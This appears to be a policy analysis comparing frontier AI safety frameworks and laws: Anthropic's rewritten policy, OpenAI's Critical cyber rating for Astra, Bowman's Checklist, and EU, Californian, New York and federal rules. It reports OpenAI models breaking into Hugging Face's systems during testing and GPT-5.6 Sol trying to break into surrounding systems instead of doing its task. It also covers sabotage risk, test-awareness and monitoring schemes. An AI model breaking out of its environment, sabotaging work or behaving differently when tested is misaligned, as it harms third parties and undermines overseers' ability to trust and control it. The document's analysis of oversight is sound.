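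Anthropic had the same problem with a threshold outside biology, for a model that could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. In February 2026 the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but wrote that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Another threshold, in version 3.0, referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI's abilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant abilities.

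The precautionary default let Anthropic add safeguards to its own models without proof that the models were dangerous, but it could hardly expect a competitor or a legislator to act on evidence that Anthropic itself found inconclusive.

### What version 3.0 put in place of fixed commitments

The higher safety levels would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by the most capable governments. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found this level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Meanwhile, American politics had turned from regulation towards competitiveness. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine their purpose.

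Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The more ambitious safeguards are now recommendations to the industry. Anthropic added a roadmap, regular risk reports and some outside review to its own plans.

The roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic describes as nonbinding and promises to grade itself on. They included starting research projects on unusually strong information security and keeping central records of AI development that AI could search for signs of misconduct. By April the company had met two of its goals by launching the security projects and completing an internal report on how long it should keep data. Neither step makes a model safer by itself. Anthropic has since replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the security projects,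 which should make it easier to tell whether the projects are working.

Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report is close to a safety case, as it must explain how the models' abilities, the ways they might cause harm and the safeguards in place relate to one another, and estimate the overall risk. The company must also describe any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends to the industry.

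Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework requires outside experts without major conflicts of interest to review a risk report in certain circumstances. The reviewers see the report with few or no redactions and publish their criticisms. When this version came out, none of Anthropic's models yet required such a review. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. This is better than the company choosing its own critics, although the trust is part of Anthropic's governance.

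The biological thresholds remained after the rewrite. In version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger the company has in mind.

### Promises that become expensive

One objection to version 3.0 is that Anthropic loosened its promise when it looked likely to become hard to keep. Version 2.2 described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have to stop training and deploying such models if the safeguards proved impossible. Anthropic restructured the policy after concluding that they might be impossible for one company, which is when the promise would have mattered most.

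In the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it had to meet. The standard had already exempted the company from stopping highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The revision extended the exemption to any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, and few companies could stop such people. Still, a capability threshold is less reassuring if the company bound by it can change the required safeguards as its models approach the threshold.

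Anthropic replies that some safeguards need collective action. It argues that if it stopped alone, its rivals would still develop the technology, possibly with less care. OpenAI has made a similar argument. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed common thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards work. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or how developers would pass it.

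Withdrawing a promise in advance is more honest than breaking it later. But Anthropic's 2023 policy was also supposed to show competitors that a company could bind itself, and they have now seen one of the most safety-minded developers loosen its commitments before they became hardest to keep. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but every company has that freedom. It would be a better sign that the new arrangement works if an outside reviewer publicly disagreed with a risk report and Anthropic then changed its plans.

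### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of AI capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" and, since April 2026, lower "tracked" levels.

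| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower level** | High: the model significantly increases an existing danger | Tracked: the risk has become significant |
| **Response** | Strong safeguards before release | Assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk |
| **Upper level** | Critical: the model creates a new kind of danger without precedent | Critical: the model poses one of the most severe threats |
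| **Response** | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | The most rigorous assessment and safeguards |

For biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. Fixing the year is a good idea because, if evaluators compared each model with the AI already on the market, every new one might look like a small improvement. No model would then reach the threshold, even if the improvements added up to a large one. A model reaches the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without a person.

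AI reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if, for several months, each new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as in 2024, for example four weeks instead of twenty. This speedup is easy to measure but comes late as a warning, because three months at that speed would already have produced as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI therefore adds an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, but that is much harder to define.

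Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if people could misuse it to change others' beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. Anthropic had considered persuasion a few months earlier and decided that it was too poorly understood for a commitment. Google DeepMind's framework therefore covers a risk that Anthropic left out, but two evaluators might apply its threshold differently.

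*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* summarises the April 2026 update, in which the company added tracked levels and raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. The new standard builds on the second of RAND's five security levels, with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals or other non-state groups. The tracked levels address the difficulty Anthropic met in biology, because a developer with an earlier level can start strengthening its safeguards before it has to decide whether a model has crossed the later threshold.

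### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra qualified, the first of its models to do so.

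The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, later provided evidence from outside the company. It tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network it had built. According to its 1 December report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists had reviewed the network's design and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April, when the institute reported that a model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

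Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all twelve attempts. A model with a 75% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. The fastest attempt took a little over five hours and cost about $50 in computing. Evaluators of biological risk have no comparable test, because they cannot safely have a model carry out the entire dangerous task in an afternoon and check whether it succeeded.

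Thesis9 explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, the network had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company. A test on one simulated network also cannot show what a model could do to "many" critical systems, although it is fairly direct evidence about the other way to meet the threshold.

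*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, also reports large gains. Astra's success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so the labels people chose in advance did not match how difficult the challenges were for the models. A company that set its threshold at the top tier would not have rated Astra Critical.

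Someone therefore still had to judge what the definition meant. But in cybersecurity the evidence can support a claim that the risk is high, which Anthropic's biology tests could not. The evidence also persuaded others to act. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of effect when it wrote its first thresholds.

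### What OpenAI did about it

At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A critic of the 2025 version pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards were. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also argued that OpenAI had committed to very little, because it hardly specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

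On 7 August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

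The threshold was not the only reason for OpenAI's precautions. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. The extra monitoring of Astra is easier to attribute to the threshold, because OpenAI introduced the monitoring when it found that the model might be Critical.

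OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced Astra's Critical rating and, on the same day, declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of forbidden cyber requests designed to get around its rules, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still get past the model's own refusals at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore added separate filters and monitoring, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

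Because the rating and the approval came at the same time, OpenAI never officially had a Critical model without safeguards it considered adequate. The company acted on its doubts more than three weeks earlier, as a precautionary rule would require, and delayed a valuable product. But OpenAI itself wrote the standard for Critical safeguards, applied it and decided when the slowdown could end. It had not written the standard in advance, so outsiders could not check whether it had met one.

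A week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public. The contrast shows a practical advantage of a fixed threshold. Anyone could see that OpenAI had reached its threshold and ask how it was responding, whereas an outsider has to read and evaluate a long argument to know whether Anthropic should have stopped. The contrast does not prove that one company was more careful, because they had different models and different evidence.

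OpenAI plans to change its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models are reaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical for the company in 2023. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a rule that governs only release would have applied too late.

### A plan in the form of a checklist

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) sets out what a developer such as Anthropic would need to do for very powerful AI to turn out well. Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, stressed that these were personal views and that most colleagues would disagree with some of them. The essay divides the future into three chapters based on how capable the best models are.

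| Chapter | State of AI | Number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | AI cannot yet replace people in every job that they can do remotely | 19 |
| Making the AI systems do our homework | AI can replace them, and does much of the safety research | 6 |
| Life after transformative AI | AI is far more capable than people in most areas | 0 |

Bowman's checklist is more a plan than the kind of checklist pilots use. It has no fixed point at which work must stop, and many of its goals, such as "largely solving" an early version of the problem of steering AI, have no agreed test of completion. The first goal is to stay close to the leading edge of AI, subject to safety constraints, because Bowman thinks a developer that falls behind will lose most of its chance to contribute. This can conflict with another goal, being ready to pause, as Anthropic's rewrite of its policy later showed.

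Bowman describes four ways to get a safety framework wrong. Commitments that are too lax permit unacceptable risks, and if they are too strict, the company pauses needlessly and loses credibility. Vague commitments build little trust, while making them too detailed too early can oblige people to do useless work.

Bowman then proposes the "LeCun Test", named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of warnings about AI catastrophe. A good framework would make another company behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone could see, if that company adopted it as binding policy and put someone in charge who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense.

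Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would probably do poorly on this test. A sceptic could set easy goals for the roadmap, meet them all and conclude in the risk report that there was little risk. Outside reviewers might object, but only when the policy required a review. A sceptic at OpenAI could decline to rate a model Critical, but given the AI Security Institute's results, that decision would look bad in public, so the failure would be visible.

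The list becomes less definite in its later parts. Bowman did not expect that anyone could write detailed criteria in advance for approving a model at ASL-4, and proposed that developers make a safety case instead. Anthropic restructured its policy in 2026 with ASL-4 still largely undefined, which supported this expectation. The third chapter has no goals. Bowman expected that by then the most important decisions would already have been made or would belong to governments and other institutions.

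The first commenter to reply at length on the Alignment Forum, where the essay appeared, objected to this empty chapter. The commenter argued that a developer cannot tell whether its early steps lead to a good outcome without describing the outcome it wants, and that governments may well borrow their plans from the people writing them now. The commenter proposed aiming for AI that matches top experts and that people can trust with difficult questions, then waiting, perhaps for five years or more, before building anything far more capable. Other commenters asked why anyone should expect a company or government that could steer such systems to steer them well.

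The same reply argued that protection against theft by the most capable states had to come earlier, at ASL-4, because AI that made research five times faster would be worth stealing long before it surpassed people at everything. The argument about timing is good, but RAND found that such security is not currently possible, which makes the demand very hard to meet. If both the reply and RAND are right, a developer would have to slow down and wait for better security. Neither the essay nor Anthropic's current policy firmly commits a developer to do that.

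Bowman's essay also assumes that danger rises fairly predictably with ability, which later test results call into question. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of cases instead of solving a very difficult task, while the more capable Astra never did. This suggests that training can make a stronger model better behaved. But Bowman also warned that models might learn to recognise when they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it appears.

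Bowman hoped that tests would provide "smoking gun" evidence clear enough to convince outsiders. Cybersecurity tests have come close, but biology tests have not. Bowman's essay also describes an urgent need, which Anthropic could not meet by itself, for respected independent organisations to judge developers' safety claims. The AI Security Institute now does some of this work, but it cannot stop a developer from releasing a model, even if the institute has just used that model to compromise a network.

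## Laws and codes that make AI developers look ahead

AI developers wrote their first safety frameworks voluntarily and could rewrite them at will. Since 2025, lawmakers in the European Union and some American states have made a written framework compulsory for the largest developers. In Europe, developers also have to search for new risks, write scenarios and forecast their own progress.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that arise from the models' abilities. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 with detailed steps for doing this. Companies can sign it or find another way to comply. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the code as the default way to show compliance. But the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose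 AI Models* (2025) states in its objectives that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

### From a fixed list to a forecast

A signatory must assess four risks, whatever it thinks of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. This part is a checklist, and it removes some of the companies' discretion over which risks to assess. Anthropic, for example, had left persuasion out of its own framework.

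The company must also compile "a list of risks that could stem from the model". The company starts from five broad headings, such as public health and fundamental rights, and considers 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other features of a model or its surroundings. This is a small horizon scan guided by a checklist. The company can consult forecasts, expert panels and members of the public, but these methods are only suggested. A company that finds no new risks can still comply if it describes how it searched.

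The company must then write "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for every risk it identifies, but it decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. Each scenario describes how one harm might come about, such as how criminals could use the model to shut down a power grid, so it is much narrower than the British government's scenarios for 2030. The company must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, though it may use a word such as "unlikely" instead of a number.

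The scenarios affect how the company tests its model, because its evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario. A company whose scenarios include only unskilled attackers could therefore try to justify weaker tests, although the code separately calls for state-of-the-art ones.

The company must then set risk tiers, which work like the capability thresholds in the companies' own frameworks. For each of the four listed risks, the tiers must be "measurable" and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must outline in advance the safeguards each tier would need, which OpenAI had not done for its Critical level. It must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not continue developing, selling or using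 the model until it has reduced the risk. The company makes that judgement itself but has to justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The most unusual duty is to forecast, for each risk with tiers, when the company will have a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions.

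Suppose a company estimates a 20% chance that its models will pass the next tier by March 2027 and a 50% chance by September 2027, and its safeguards take nine months to build. If it plans for September, it will start building them in December 2026, and there is a 50% chance that a model will pass the tier by the time they are ready. To keep that chance to 20%, it would have to start in June 2026. The code doesn't tell companies which date to plan for, but the AI Office can ask why a company hasn't started work on its safeguards.

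Companies also have some control over whether these forecasts come true, because they decide what to train and when. They should know more about their own plans than any outside panel, but they may prefer a late date, which makes expensive safeguards look less urgent. The code lets them use forecasts produced with other developers, and a shared forecast could hide disagreements between companies, just as the ministry's median hid the split among its experts.

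Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must also send the AI Office a report in which it explains why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. If one of those conditions occurs, the signatory must update the report. This amounts to a signpost with a trigger, although it triggers a new assessment and not necessarily a stronger safeguard.

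The AI Office needs people who can judge companies' forecasts. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting worried that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to watch developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended a foresight unit and an AI safety team of 100 people. Without such staff, companies could be required to make forecasts that officials have no independent way to check.

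### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a more demanding bill. SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request. The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

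The statute requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes, among other things, how they set and assess capability thresholds (Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*). Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* adds that the framework must cover internal governance, the security of unreleased models and incident response, and that companies must review it every year. The risks covered are single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, crimes an AI commits by itself or loss of control.

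According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A poor framework can therefore be legal. The requirement to "comply with" the framework has more force, because it turns a company's promises into legal duties. The drawback is that this makes precise promises riskier. If a company promises four weeks of outside testing and stops after three, the attorney general can point to the breach, but a promise of "appropriate testing" could mean almost anything.

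A company can also change its promises if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic loosened its commitments in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. Companies can also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

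New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. The two laws differ mainly in who oversees developers. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them and report on them every year, whereas California relies mainly on its attorney general and on incident reports to its emergency services office.

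| | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foresight duties** | Risk search, scenarios, tiers and timing forecasts | An account of how the company sets and assesses thresholds | Largely the same as California |
| **Who checks** | The AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework | The attorney general | A new state office and the attorney general |
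| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Start of enforcement** | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

For a company with revenue of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million fine would be 0.002% of revenue. A single fine that small would hardly influence the company, so the Californian law depends more on bad publicity and the threat of fines for repeated violations.

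California's first big court case against a frontier developer is only partly a test of SB 53. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). Bonta sued on 16 November. The lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026)). The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. However, the unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of most other laws, so SB 53 could still matter.

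The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. If courts accept such arguments, a developer's scenarios could become evidence against it. A company that described its agents escaping and then did nothing might look worse than one that never considered the possibility. That gives company lawyers a reason to keep scenarios vague. The European code reduces this problem, because a signatory that writes no scenarios is also at fault.

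### Three proposals in Congress

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three federal proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also use independent testers, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them, so it would also cover unreleased models like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

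The SAFE AI Act also has the strongest requirement to plan ahead. The government could require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs. Inputs such as computing power are easier to measure, but capping them could still let capabilities grow quickly as AI methods become more efficient. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts these efficiency gains at around 400% a year. A bound on capabilities would avoid this loophole, but it would need a test that still works on models much better than today's.

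Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. At the pace the Government Office for Science cited, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow about 58-fold in that time. Regulators could use the wait to hire evaluators and develop tests, but a test they wrote at the start might be far too easy by the end.

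### Exact duties and broad ones

Laws on AI involve a trade-off between exact rules and broad standards. Regulators can enforce exact rules more easily, but these go out of date, while broad standards last longer but leave companies partly to judge their own compliance.

Exact computing thresholds can quickly become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that this part of the law would cover 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models. If the computing needed for the same ability falls by three-quarters each year, after two years developers can match a 10²⁶-operation model with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the Californian and the European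 thresholds. Ball adds that thresholds written before "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training at the end, would have missed some of the best of them.

Lawmakers can update such numbers. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the state's definitions, and the European drafters proposed reviewing the safety chapter about every two years. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, since a firm at the frontier is easier to identify than a model that changes almost weekly. That would solve much of the problem of deciding whom the rules cover, but regulators would still have to decide what those firms must do.

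Broad duties have so far produced weak frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have reached 52%. The criteria came from risk management in other safety-critical industries, so a low score didn't mean that a company had broken the law. Companies generally set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and had no systematic way to look for unknown dangers. The European code now requires them to look for unknown dangers, which they were evidently not doing well by themselves.

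CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Such laws can bring lagging companies up to common practice but do little to improve that practice. The European drafters tried to avoid this by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods, so that the duty grows stricter as methods improve. Someone must still decide what counts as state of the art, and the leading companies know the most about it.

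To address self-grading, Ball proposes private certifiers that the government authorises and oversees. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Certifiers could try different methods, and a bad certifier would be easier to replace than a bad statute. However, developers might choose the most lenient certifier, and a reckless company could decline certification. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also had a safeguard, a yearly government report on whether auditors remained independent of the companies they audited (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

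California has not fully decided between exact and broad duties. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say the state must settle how detailed frameworks should be, among other questions, as it puts SB 53 into practice. They see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules, which is a good reason to start with broad duties if companies disclose enough to be compared.

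Europe's timing forecasts combine some advantages of both kinds of duty. The company has to commit to dates or probabilities, but lawmakers do not have to guess which abilities will matter in five years, because a company that reaches one tier must then forecast when it will reach the next. The AI Office can also grade the forecasts without relying on the company's self-assessment. It could record each estimate and the date the company passed the tier, then ask for earlier preparation from any developer whose models repeatedly pass tiers sooner than forecast.
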